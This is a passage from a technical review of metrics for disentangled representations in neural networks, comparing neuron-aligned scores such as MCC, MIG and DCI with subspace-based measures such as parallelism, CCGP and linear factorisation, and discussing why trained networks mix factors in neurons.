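Correlation between the factors inflates MCC. A neuron that mixes two correlated factors correlates strongly with both, so the score rises although the mixing stays the same. In the 30-degree rotation, MCC rises from 0.87 when the factors are independent to 0.94 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues observed values of up to 0.97 for linearly mixed codes, almost the score of a perfectly aligned code. Rotation by exactly 45 degrees is an exception because one neuron then carries only the difference between the factors, which correlates weakly with either of them. At the same correlation of 0.9, MCC falls to 0.60.

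Metrics that subtract the second-best neuron's score from the best neuron's err in the other direction, scoring pure neurons too low when factors are correlated. Suppose each neuron copies a different factor and the factors have a correlation of 0.9. The first neuron explains all of the variance in the first factor, but the second explains 81% of it, so SAP is only 0.19. Joshi and colleagues found that MIG also fell for aligned codes, from about 0.8 to 0.2, as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

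DCI disentanglement was close to zero for linearly mixed codes of ten factors, whatever the correlation. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because a linear probe can recover every factor from such a code. Their complaint is fair if the goal is linear recovery, but the low score is correct if the goal is one factor per neuron. They measure the amount of mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching of activity space, and treat a value of 1 as no mixing. But every rotation has a condition number of 1, including the 45-degree one, so their scale measures distortion rather than distance from the neuron axes.

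### Missing factors and extra neurons

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the metrics fall when information is lost. They started with ten independent factors and kept only some of them, each in its own neuron. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because their version averages only over matched pairs. The linear probe's $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors kept.

The paper's main result for DCI is that disentanglement is still perfect after nine of the ten factors are lost. A proof supports this by showing that a factor no neuron can predict receives almost no importance and drops out of the weighted average. However, the caption of the corresponding plot describes a steady decline. The difference may come from scaling. Eastwood and colleagues require each factor's importances to sum to 1, which gives a lost factor as much weight as any other. The one remaining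 neuron would then appear equally important for all ten factors and score 0. Anyone reporting DCI should therefore state how the importances are scaled and also report informativeness, which falls in either case.

Leaving out a factor does no harm if the others determine it. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so a layer that represents current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. $R^2$ and DCI stayed near 1 when the omitted factor was the cube of one that remained. When the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, the scores on every metric followed the same pattern as when an independent factor was omitted, so none showed that the omission was harmless. Dependence between factors can also lower the DCI score of a perfect code. If one factor is the cube of another and each has its own neuron, a nonlinear probe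 can use either neuron to predict either factor, so the importance spreads over both neurons.

Codes with more neurons than factors distort DCI and MCC in opposite ways. When every neuron was a weighted sum of all five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 neurons per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the layer as a whole was no less mixed. A plausible reason is that, among many random mixtures, a few happen to lie close to a factor's direction, and the probe relies on those.

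When each factor had its own group of neurons, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew from two neurons to ten, even though every neuron was pure and each group determined its factor. In the larger groups, each neuron was active for one interval of the factor's values, so no single neuron correlated well with the factor across its whole range. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 for these codes, but only plain copying left every metric stable.

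With few samples, even noise can score well on MCC, because the matching picks the largest of many random correlations. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many neurons as samples. Their approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ neurons and $n$ samples, gives only 0.48, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but both values are far from zero. They consider MCC unreliable once the number of neurons exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. A language-model layer with 4,096 neurons and a few hundred labelled examples is far beyond that limit. They recommend computing every metric on random activity of the same size and reporting the result as a baseline.

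All of these codes come from formulas, and the tests exclude discrete factors and noisy encoders. The tests show that the errors are possible, but they don't measure how often trained networks produce them.

### High scores for mixed codes

Mahon and colleagues focused on the opposite failure, in which a mixed code scores too well. One cause is that most metrics can match two factors to the same neuron. In their example, a network is given blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. Neuron 1 is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle, and 0 or 1 at random for the other two. It predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each, while neuron 2 is noise. Both factors are therefore matched to neuron 1, which has 0.19 bits of mutual information with each, and MIG is 0.19.

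If neuron 2 now learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the layer is closer to one neuron per factor, because neuron 1 only has to lose its information about shape to get there. But neuron 2 is now the second most informative neuron about shape, so the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07 and MIG falls to 0.13. SAP, computed from accuracies, falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

Mahon and colleagues make the same criticism of DCI, but it holds only for the average of disentanglement and completeness. With mutual information as the measure of importance, disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.24, because neuron 2 encodes only one factor. Completeness falls by more, because two neurons now share the information about shape. This is a reason to report the two scores separately. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) similarly reports DCI disentanglement beside MIG, because MIG does not penalize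 a neuron for encoding several factors.

The other cause is information that cannot be read from any single neuron. In the tetrahedron of shape and colour, the three neurons are $r_1 = s$, $r_2 = c$ and $r_3 = sc$. The third neuron is as mixed as a neuron can be, but on its own it carries no information about either factor, because it is $+1$ for half of the squares and half of the circles, and likewise for the colours. MIG, SAP and MCC are therefore all 1, and so is DCI disentanglement with a linear probe. Yet shape is present twice, in neuron 1 and in the product of neurons 2 and 3. A probe trained on this same code to recognise shape in red objects could not classify the blue ones, so a perfect neuron-aligned score does not rule out strong nonlinear mixing.

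The choice of probe can also produce high scores. Eastwood and colleagues computed DCI on the raw pixels of about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven known factors. With a random forest as the probe, the pixels scored 0.84 for disentanglement, compared with 0.39 for a β-VAE trained on the photographs. With a small neural network as the probe, the pixels scored only 0.22. The forest can probably find individual pixels that each predict one factor, such as those in a patch of background, and leave thousands of others unused.

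### Single-neuron classification and neuron knockout

Mahon and colleagues propose two replacement metrics. Both begin with a one-to-one matching that maximises the total mutual information between factors and neurons.

Single-neuron classification (SNC) measures how well the matched neuron identifies its factor alone. The calculation sorts the neuron's activity into as many bins as the factor has values, pairs the bins with the values, and finds the accuracy $a$. It then corrects for the accuracy $r$ expected by chance:

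$$\mathrm{SNC} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a-r}{1-r}\right)$$

Neuron knockout (NK) is the difference in accuracy between a nonlinear probe on all the neurons and one on all except the matched neuron:

$$\mathrm{NK} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all neurons}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all but the matched neuron}}$$

SNC is high only if the factor can be read from a single neuron, and NK is high only if the other neurons do not also encode it. The table shows both metrics for shape and colour, with all accuracies corrected for chance.

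| Code | MIG | SNC | NK | Linear probe on all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned square: $s,\ c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square rotated by 45° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron: $s,\ c,\ sc$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the rotated square, one neuron identifies shape with 75% accuracy, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. In the tetrahedron, SNC does not detect the hidden copy, but NK does, because a nonlinear probe can recover shape without error by multiplying the two remaining neurons' activations.

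The new metrics improve how factors are matched to neurons and how hidden copies of a factor are found, but they are even stricter in requiring a single neuron to encode each factor. Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe over the whole layer would detect a factor encoded along any line in activity space, whereas SNC requires that line to be a neuron axis.

They applied both metrics to VAEs from six training methods on three image datasets. For β-VAEs trained on rendered 3D shapes, SNC averaged 20% over the factors, while a linear probe on all neurons reached 79% and a nonlinear probe reached 99.8%. Removing the matched neuron lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. For PartedVAE, a partly supervised method, SNC was 68%, about the same as the linear probe's 65%, and knockout lowered accuracy by 42 points. Of the metrics they compared, SNC correlated most strongly with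 accuracy on unseen combinations of factors.

Mahon and colleagues conclude that the β-VAEs held much of their information in nonlinear codes spread over several neurons, because nonlinear probes did better than linear ones. That gap alone is weak evidence, since a nonlinear probe also does better when a single neuron encodes a factor nonlinearly. The knockout result is stronger evidence because it shows that the information survives without the matched neuron, but it does not show whether the remaining neurons hold a linear mixture or something more complicated.

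A low knockout score also has an advantage. If one neuron holds all the information about a factor, damage to that neuron destroys that information. Mahon and colleagues note that tolerance to such damage was one of the original arguments for distributing information over many neurons, and they accept that this tolerance conflicts with disentanglement in their strict sense.

### Reading a low score

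Neurons that each encode only one factor can still score low. Their SAP can be low because the factors are correlated or because the relationship between neuron and factor is curved. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example in which each neuron is the fifteenth power of its own factor, and SAP is 0.32. Duplicate neurons lower MIG and SAP, and redundant factors lower DCI. Researchers have to check for these causes before attributing a low score to mixing, for instance by comparing metrics that the causes affect differently.

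If mixing is the cause, users cannot ignore or edit a factor through its own units, which Kumar and colleagues had hoped would be possible. In the 45-degree rotation, changing either factor alters both neurons equally, and silencing one neuron damages both factors.

The score does not show that the factors are hard to recover or that they interfere with each other. Eastwood and colleagues compared three representations of the robot-arm photographs, all with almost the same DCI disentanglement: an artificial code that linearly mixes the true factor values, the compressed layer of an ordinary VAE, and a layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on a different set of photographs.

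| Representation | Disentanglement | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly mixed factor values | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The mixed factor values and the two trained networks all contain nearly complete information about the factors. A linear probe is enough to recover the factors from the mixed values, but the two networks need more complex probes to reach their best accuracy. The disentanglement score alone cannot distinguish these cases. It therefore does not rule out the possibility raised in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) that a layer of mixed neurons has separate subspaces for its factors, which are not aligned with the neuron axes.

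A linear probe cannot settle that question either, because it can succeed when the factors' directions almost coincide. If $r_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $r_2 = 0.1z_2$, the directions for the two factors are less than six degrees apart. The probe still recovers $z_1$ as $r_1 - 10r_2$ with an $R^2$ of 1, but it multiplies any noise in the second neuron by ten. The probe also gets an $R^2$ of 1 on the 45-degree rotation, where the directions are perpendicular and reading out a factor does not amplify noise.

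## How can structure be measured without relying on single neurons?

A score that does not depend on the neuron axes has to compare directions in activity space with one another and require more than a successful linear probe. Several measures do both, but they test different properties, so a code can pass one and fail another.

### A definition based on transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, base their definition on changes in the world. Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. An object that leaves the grid at one edge comes back at the opposite edge, and the colours form a circle. Any two colour changes combine into another colour change, and any colour change can be undone by another, so together they form what mathematicians call a group. The horizontal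 moves and the vertical moves are also groups. Each group changes one property of the object without affecting the others.

A representation is disentangled, by this definition, if activity space splits into subspaces and each group of transformations changes the activity in its own subspace only. For the grid, the representation is then a sum of three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{horizontal}} + r_{\text{vertical}} + r_{\text{colour}}$$

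When the object changes colour, $r_{\text{colour}}$ changes and the other two parts stay the same.

Suppose two neurons store the cosine and sine of the hue angle for twelve evenly spaced colours. Each step to the next colour rotates this pair of values by 30 degrees, which is the same as multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Higgins and colleagues call a disentangled representation *linear* if every transformation works like this. A single neuron that stored the colour's number, from 1 to 12, would be disentangled but not linear, because a step adds 1 to every number except 12, from which it subtracts 11.

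The definition does not refer to neurons, and it allows each subspace to have any dimension and coordinates. In the rotated square of shape and colour, the shape subspace is the diagonal line $r_1 = r_2$ and the colour subspace is the other diagonal. Switching the shape reverses the component along the first diagonal and leaves the component along the second unchanged, so the rotated square is as disentangled as the aligned one. The trapezium does not meet the definition, because switching a red square to a red circle also changes $r_2$ from 1.5 to 0.5, and no other choice of subspaces avoids this.

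The subspaces need not be perpendicular either. A skewed code like the earlier one, with $r_1 = s + c$ and $r_2 = 0.1c$, satisfies the definition although its two directions almost coincide. Measures that penalise this code add a condition that is not in the definition.

Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how the researcher divides up the transformations. A code with one subspace for position is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count separately. Three-dimensional orientation can't be divided by axis and needs a single subspace, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order. Higgins and colleagues assume that a suitable division is given and do not offer a score. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*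 (2020) later set out to measure disentanglement under the linear version of their definition.

### Linear factorisation

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measure how closely each representation matches a sum of one vector per factor value, a form that they also prove necessary for a strict kind of compositional generalisation. The calculation has four steps:

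1. Subtract the mean representation from every representation.
2. For each value of each factor, average the representations of all inputs with that value. This gives one vector $u_{k,v}$ for value $v$ of factor $k$.
3. Predict each representation by adding the vectors for its factor values.
4. Compare the squared error of these predictions with the total variance.

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left\| r(x) - \sum_k u_{k,v_k(x)} \right\|^2}{\sum_x \left\| r(x) \right\|^2}$$

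In the aligned square, the average for squares is $(1, 0)$ and the average for red objects is $(0, 1)$. Their sum is $(1, 1)$, which is the red square. The other three points also fit exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. In the rotated square, the two averages are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and their sum is again the red square, $(0, 1.41)$. $R^2$ stays 1 under any rotation, because the averages rotate with the points and the lengths in the formula do not change.

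Interaction leaves a residual. $R^2$ is 0.89 for the trapezium and 0.67 for the tetrahedron $r = (s, c, sc)$. But 0.67 is also the expected score for four random points in a large layer, since the averages can fit two of the three dimensions that four points span. With $K$ factors of $n$ values each, the expected score for random points is

$$\frac{K(n-1)}{n^K - 1}$$

which is only 0.03 for three factors with ten values. A given $R^2$ therefore means little without the size of the grid or a random baseline. The averages also need all combinations to be about equally common. If most red objects are squares, the average for red objects contains part of the effect of shape.

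Uselis and colleagues adjust the representations before computing $R^2$. They keep only the directions that linear probes for the factors use, which discards unrelated information. They then whiten the result, rescaling it to equal variance in every direction. Without whitening, a single strong factor can hide an interaction. If the shape neuron in the tetrahedron were ten times as active, $R^2$ would rise from 0.67 to 0.99 even though the interaction would be unchanged. Pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baselines between 0.12 and 0.42.

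### Angles between factor subspaces

The skewed code also has an $R^2$ of 1, because it is an exact sum. A separate measure has to show that its two directions almost coincide. If $a$ and $d$ are the directions for two factors, the angle $\theta$ between them follows from

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^\top d}{\|a\|\,\|d\|}$$

For subspaces with more dimensions, the usual method is to put an orthonormal basis for each subspace in the columns of a matrix, $A$ for one and $D$ for the other. The singular values of $A^\top D$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The largest cosine is for the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. If all the cosines are zero, the subspaces are perpendicular.

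Random directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular. With 768 neurons, their average absolute cosine is about 0.03, so a small cosine between the directions for two factors is weak evidence that training separated them. An untrained network is a better baseline than random directions. Uselis and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions for different factors in pretrained encoders, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. Directions for the same factor had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, well short of parallel.

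### Parallelism and generalisation across conditions

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced two widely used measures in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas of monkeys that had learned which action each of four pictures required and whether that action led to a reward. The required actions switched without warning between two contexts. Combining context, action and reward gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split, called a dichotomy, is a possible binary variable.

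The parallelism score measures whether a variable has the same direction in every condition. The calculation pairs each condition $p_i$ on one side of the dichotomy with a condition $q_i$ on the other and takes the direction between their mean responses:

$$v_i = \frac{f(p_i)-f(q_i)}{\|f(p_i)-f(q_i)\|}$$

The score is the average cosine between these directions, using the pairing that gives the highest average. Four conditions on each side can be paired in 24 ways, and each pairing gives four directions and six cosines between them. In the aligned square, the direction from circle to square is $(1, 0)$ for both red and blue objects, so the parallelism score for shape is 1. In the rotated square, the direction is $(0.71, 0.71)$ for both colours, and the score is still 1 because rotation preserves the angle between any two directions. In the trapezium, the direction tilts up for red objects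 and down for blue ones, and the score falls to 0.6.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) tests whether a decoder trained under some conditions works under others. For shape, this is the earlier test of training a probe on red objects and applying it to blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on three of the four conditions on each side of a dichotomy and tested it on the remaining two. They repeated this for every choice $T$ of training conditions and averaged the accuracies:

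$$\mathrm{CCGP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{T}\ \mathrm{accuracy}\left(\text{classifier trained on } T,\ \text{tested on the other conditions}\right)$$

CCGP depends on the angle between the shape and colour directions as well as on parallelism. If the two directions have equal length and shape and colour do not interact, a boundary halfway between the red points and perpendicular to the line joining them classifies both blue points correctly only when the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees. In the skewed code, the lines for shape are exactly parallel, but changing the colour moves the points so that both blue points fall on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy on the blue objects is 50%.

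Accuracy can also fall reliably below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) trained a classifier to tell from hippocampal activity whether a participant's own position was on the left or the right of a screen, then tested it on the position of prey. CCGP was 0.73 for the prey the participant had chosen and 0.32 for the prey not chosen. A value so far below 0.5 means that the neurons encode the unchosen prey's position along roughly the same axis as the participant's own, but with left and right swapped.

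Rotating the whole layer does not change CCGP if the classifier treats all directions alike. But Bernardi and colleagues first rescaled each neuron's activity to the same variance, a common step that depends on the neuron axes. Rescaling can change the angles in less regular codes, but it makes no difference for the two square codes because both neurons already have equal variance.

### Variance in separate subspaces

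*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) compares two ways a network can make an object easy to recognise. The network can discard information about the object's pose (invariance), or it can keep that information in directions that do not overlap with those for other properties (factorisation).

To measure the factorisation of pose, they vary the pose while everything else in the scene stays fixed, and record how much the activity varies. They then average over poses, so that the remaining variance comes from the other properties, and find the principal components that contain 90% of it. These components span the subspace of the other factors. The score is the share of the variance due to pose that lies outside this subspace:

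$$\text{factorisation} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance due to pose inside the other factors' subspace}}{\text{total variance due to pose}}$$

For two factors with one direction each, this is $1 - \cos^2\theta$. Invariance is one minus the ratio of the variance due to pose to the variance due to all factors together. Since the 90% cut-off is arbitrary, Lindsey and Issa also compute a version without it. If $C_p$ is the covariance matrix of the activity when only pose varies and $C_o$ the matrix when the other factors vary, this version is

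$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_p^\top C_o)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C_p^\top C_p)\,\operatorname{tr}(C_o^\top C_o)}}$$

The two versions gave similar results.

Lindsey and Issa first analysed recordings from 128 sites in each of two areas of the monkey visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, which is a later stage. Object identity was more factorised from position and background than in data with shuffled object labels, and factorisation was higher in the inferior temporal cortex. To test whether decoding depended on factorisation, they rotated the average responses to each object into the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This preserves the amount of variation between objects and within each object but, unlike a rotation of the whole layer, changes the angle between the two. Decoding of object identity became much less accurate in both areas.

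Lindsey and Issa then tested many image networks on 4,000 pictures, made from 100 scenes with ten versions each for background, lighting, pose and camera viewpoint. Trained networks factorised all four properties more than an untrained one. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced it for pose and viewpoint. Across 12 datasets of monkey and human brain activity and behaviour, networks with higher factorisation tended to match the data better, and classification accuracy did not fully explain this. They acknowledge that the comparison is correlational because they did not manipulate factorisation in the networks. They also point out that pure neurons, separate brain regions and mixed neurons with separate directions could all produce the same factorisation score.

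### Decodable but not separate

The table compares the measures on noise-free codes for binary shape and colour. The last three columns are for shape.

| Code | Linear probe accuracy | Linear factorisation $R^2$ | Angle between average directions | Parallelism score | CCGP | Lindsey–Issa factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned square: $s,\ c$ | 1 | 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
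| Skewed: $s+c,\ 0.1c$ | 1 | 1 | 6° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Trapezium: $s,\ c+\tfrac12 sc$ | 1 | 0.89 | 90° | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tetrahedron: $s,\ c,\ sc$ | 1 | 0.67 | 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Linear probes decode both factors perfectly from all five codes. In the skewed code, only the angle, CCGP and the variance-based score reveal the overlap. The tetrahedron gets a perfect factorisation score because colour does not affect the average position along the shape axis, and the variance due to shape lies outside the average direction for colour. But the direction for shape is different for each colour. Lindsey and Issa note that their score does not require any particular geometry within a factor's subspace, including parallel directions. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a decoder will transfer, so researchers who care about transfer should also report parallelism or CCGP.

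The same gap between decoding and transfer occurs in neural recordings. In the 900 milliseconds starting shortly after the picture appeared, Bernardi and colleagues could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. Fascianelli and colleagues could decode the task rule in one of their two monkeys while the cue was visible, but CCGP was again at chance. The representation of the rule began to generalise only after the cue disappeared.

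Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. Its task was to output whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. A linear classifier could decode all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups from the second hidden layer almost perfectly. Only the two trained variables had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) or parallelism score above what random arrangements would produce, so decoding accuracy alone would not have revealed what the network had learned to represent.

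In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the two measures to Llama and Qwen models. The models had to choose left or right for made-up words, and at unannounced points all the correct responses reversed. In some sessions, after a single error, a model responded correctly to words it had not yet seen since the reversal. In those sessions, the representation of context had the kind of geometry that supports generalisation, mainly in the middle and higher layers. When Zeng and Wang trained the higher layers towards this geometry, such sessions became 2.7 times as common, which is stronger evidence that the geometry matters than a correlation alone would be.

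### Containment, purity and interference

A researcher who has found a candidate subspace can test it directly. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* proposes four scores, each from a linear probe. For gender as the concept and profession as the other concept, they are:

| Score | Activity given to the probe | What the probe predicts | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
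| Retention | inside the gender subspace | gender | as accurate as on the whole layer |
| Leakage | outside it | gender | no better than always guessing the commonest value |
| Purity | inside it | profession | as many errors as guessing |
| Interference | outside it | profession | no more errors than on the whole layer |

High retention and low leakage mean the subspace contains the concept. High purity and low interference mean it is disentangled from the other concept, an idea adapted from Higgins and colleagues.

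The first experiment used the language model BERT and short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. It compared several methods for estimating a subspace, including logistic regression, which uses the weights of a trained classifier, and LEACE, which erases all linear information about a concept. Retention and leakage are accuracies, and purity and interference are error rates, all in per cent.

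| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender: logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender: LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession: ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession: logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession: LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

Retention can slightly exceed the ideal because a probe with fewer inputs overfits less.

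Both methods find a gender subspace from which a probe can predict gender almost perfectly. But after the logistic-regression subspace is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy from what remains. BERT stores gender redundantly, so other subspaces may also have high retention, and they may form different angles with another factor's subspace. Reporting leakage alongside retention exposes this problem. LEACE reduces the leakage to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from guessing.

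The results also depend on which concept's subspace is tested. Removing the LEACE gender subspace raises the error for profession by only about one percentage point, but removing the profession subspace raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender subspace has only one dimension, which is too few to separate 28 professions, and removing it can do little damage to profession classification. Its ideal purity is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement, and researchers should test both subspaces.

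The second experiment tested phoneme and speaker subspaces in HuBERT, a speech model. For phonemes, LEACE gave 82.6% retention and 29.6% leakage, compared with 87.8% accuracy on the whole layer and 7.8% from guessing. Removing either subspace hardly affected recognition of the other property. But speaker information was poorly contained in its subspace, with 48.9% of predictions correct inside it and 54.4% outside.

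One reason is that the test used new speakers. The researchers divided the data into three sets, for estimating the subspace, training the probes and testing them. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to estimate the subspace. When the subspace and the probes came from the same 40 speakers, all the scores looked nearly ideal. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 other speakers helped, but good containment then needed many dimensions. With 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, leakage fell to 6.9%, but a probe inside the "speaker" subspace also identified about 70% of the phonemes.

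### Chance, labels and curved codes

In a layer of $N$ neurons, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of up to $N+1$ examples, including a random one. Held-out examples guard against this, but if they come from the same combinations of factors as the training examples, they do not test whether the factors are separate. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) does, because it holds out whole conditions. To set chance levels, Bernardi and colleagues compared decoding accuracy with shuffled data, and CCGP with a model that moves each condition's cloud of points to a random location. This model keeps the conditions decodable and randomizes only their arrangement.

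Random subspaces are another useful control. In HuBERT, a probe identified 57.9% of phonemes from a random subspace with no more dimensions than the phoneme subspace. Identifying 60% from a subspace found by some method would therefore show almost nothing about that method, even though guessing is right only 7.8% of the time.

Searching for a good rotation adds still more freedom, since a rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable parameters. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) therefore compares a learned rotation with fixed ones. The method divides a layer's rotated coordinates into groups, called subspaces, and adjusts the rotation so that, within each subspace, every point lies close to its nearest neighbour. Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, a language model in which earlier work had traced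 how certain information flows. They replaced the activity in one subspace at a time with its value for a different input, then measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. The average score was 0.71 for the learned rotation but 0.21 for both the original neuron axes and a random rotation, which rules out the explanation that any rotation would do.

A nonlinear map is even more flexible than a linear one. Uselis and colleagues use only linear readouts, partly because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorise every combination and make almost any encoder look compositional.

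Most subspace-based measures need the same factor labels as neuron-aligned metrics. Linear factorisation and CCGP also need many combinations of factor values. Huang and Hahn avoid labels during the search, but someone still has to work out afterwards what each subspace represents. Lindsey and Issa used films instead of labels, comparing frames 200 milliseconds apart. They attributed the differences to moving objects in films shot by a nearly stationary observer, and to the changing viewpoint in films shot by someone walking around. The results agreed with those from their controlled images, although such films cannot isolate a factor completely. Neither method helps if the researcher has overlooked a factor.

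Linear measures can miss factors that are encoded nonlinearly. Suppose that two neurons represent colour as a colour wheel, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre. If the hues are evenly spaced and the two saturations, 1 and 2, are equally common, the average representation for each saturation is zero. No linear probe can recover saturation, but linear factorisation still gives an $R^2$ of 0.9 because hue accounts for most of the variance. A nonlinear probe would recover saturation. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on held-out data is therefore a useful check for curved codes, although a successful nonlinear probe shows only that the information is present, not that it has its own subspace.

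## Why do some trained networks mix factors in each neuron while others keep them apart?

A layer can keep its factors in perfectly separate subspaces whether each neuron encodes one factor or several. Training can favour single-factor neurons only if something in the network, the data or the training method treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

### When the neuron axes are special

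Weighted sums do not treat the neuron axes differently from other directions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) explains that if we rotate this vector and apply the matching rotation to the weights that read from it and write to it, the output stays the same for every input. A neuron-aligned score for the residual stream therefore depends on a choice of axes that does not affect what the network computes.

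When a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the next weight matrix cannot absorb a rotation that comes before it. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), randomly rotating the representation in a trained network raised the error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained.

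*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special. According to the paper, a privileged basis encourages features to align with the neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function causes representations to align with particular axes. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, on small images, using activation functions that worked along chosen directions instead of the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. To locate the representations, Bird swept a narrow cone through activity space and measured the share of points inside it. After training, the points clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites, not around the neuron axes. They did not cluster this way before training.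 This is good evidence that the activation function causes representations to align with its own axes, although, as Bird acknowledges, clustering around an axis does not prove that the axis encodes a single concept.

The training algorithm can also depend on the axes. If we rotate the starting weights in a way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged, plain gradient descent produces the same solution, rotated. Adam, a widely used alternative, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, and these sizes change under rotation. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but had rotated weights inside their attention heads. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the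 relevant weight products differed by 56%. Adam is therefore sensitive to the axes, but this experiment does not show that it aligns factors with them.

### Sharing neurons across contexts

Jarvis and colleagues explain the mixed units in their ReLU networks by matching each network to a simpler one, called a gated linear network. A ReLU unit is linear whenever it is active, so it behaves like a linear unit with a switch. A gated linear network has explicit switches that turn groups of units, called pathways, on or off for each input. The rest of the network is linear, so the researchers could calculate how fast each pathway learns. They looked for switches that made the gated network's error follow the ReLU network's error throughout training.

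In the main task, the input specifies an object and one of three contexts, and the network must output the properties the object has in that context. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one, so the network must suppress those specific to the other two contexts.

The matching gated network has four pathways. One is always active and learns the average output. The other three are each active in two of the three contexts, so no unit is active in only one context. The table shows how these pathways can produce a property that applies only in context A, assuming for simplicity that each pathway contributes the same amount whenever it is active.

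| Pathway | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Active in A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Active in A and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Active in B and C | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the shared pathways produce unwanted output in contexts B and C, and the last pathway cancels it.

Separate pathways for each context could also solve the task, but they learn more slowly. The speed of a linear pathway depends on how strongly its inputs correlate with the target outputs, summed over the examples for which it is active. A pathway active in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a pathway active in one. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway can never speed it up. Combined with a limit on which switching patterns a single ReLU layer can implement, this proof leaves only pathways active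 in one context and pathways active in two as candidates. In simulations, the two-context pathways learned faster, and only they matched the ReLU network. Because this last step relies on simulations with one dataset, the result does not cover every task that involves contexts.

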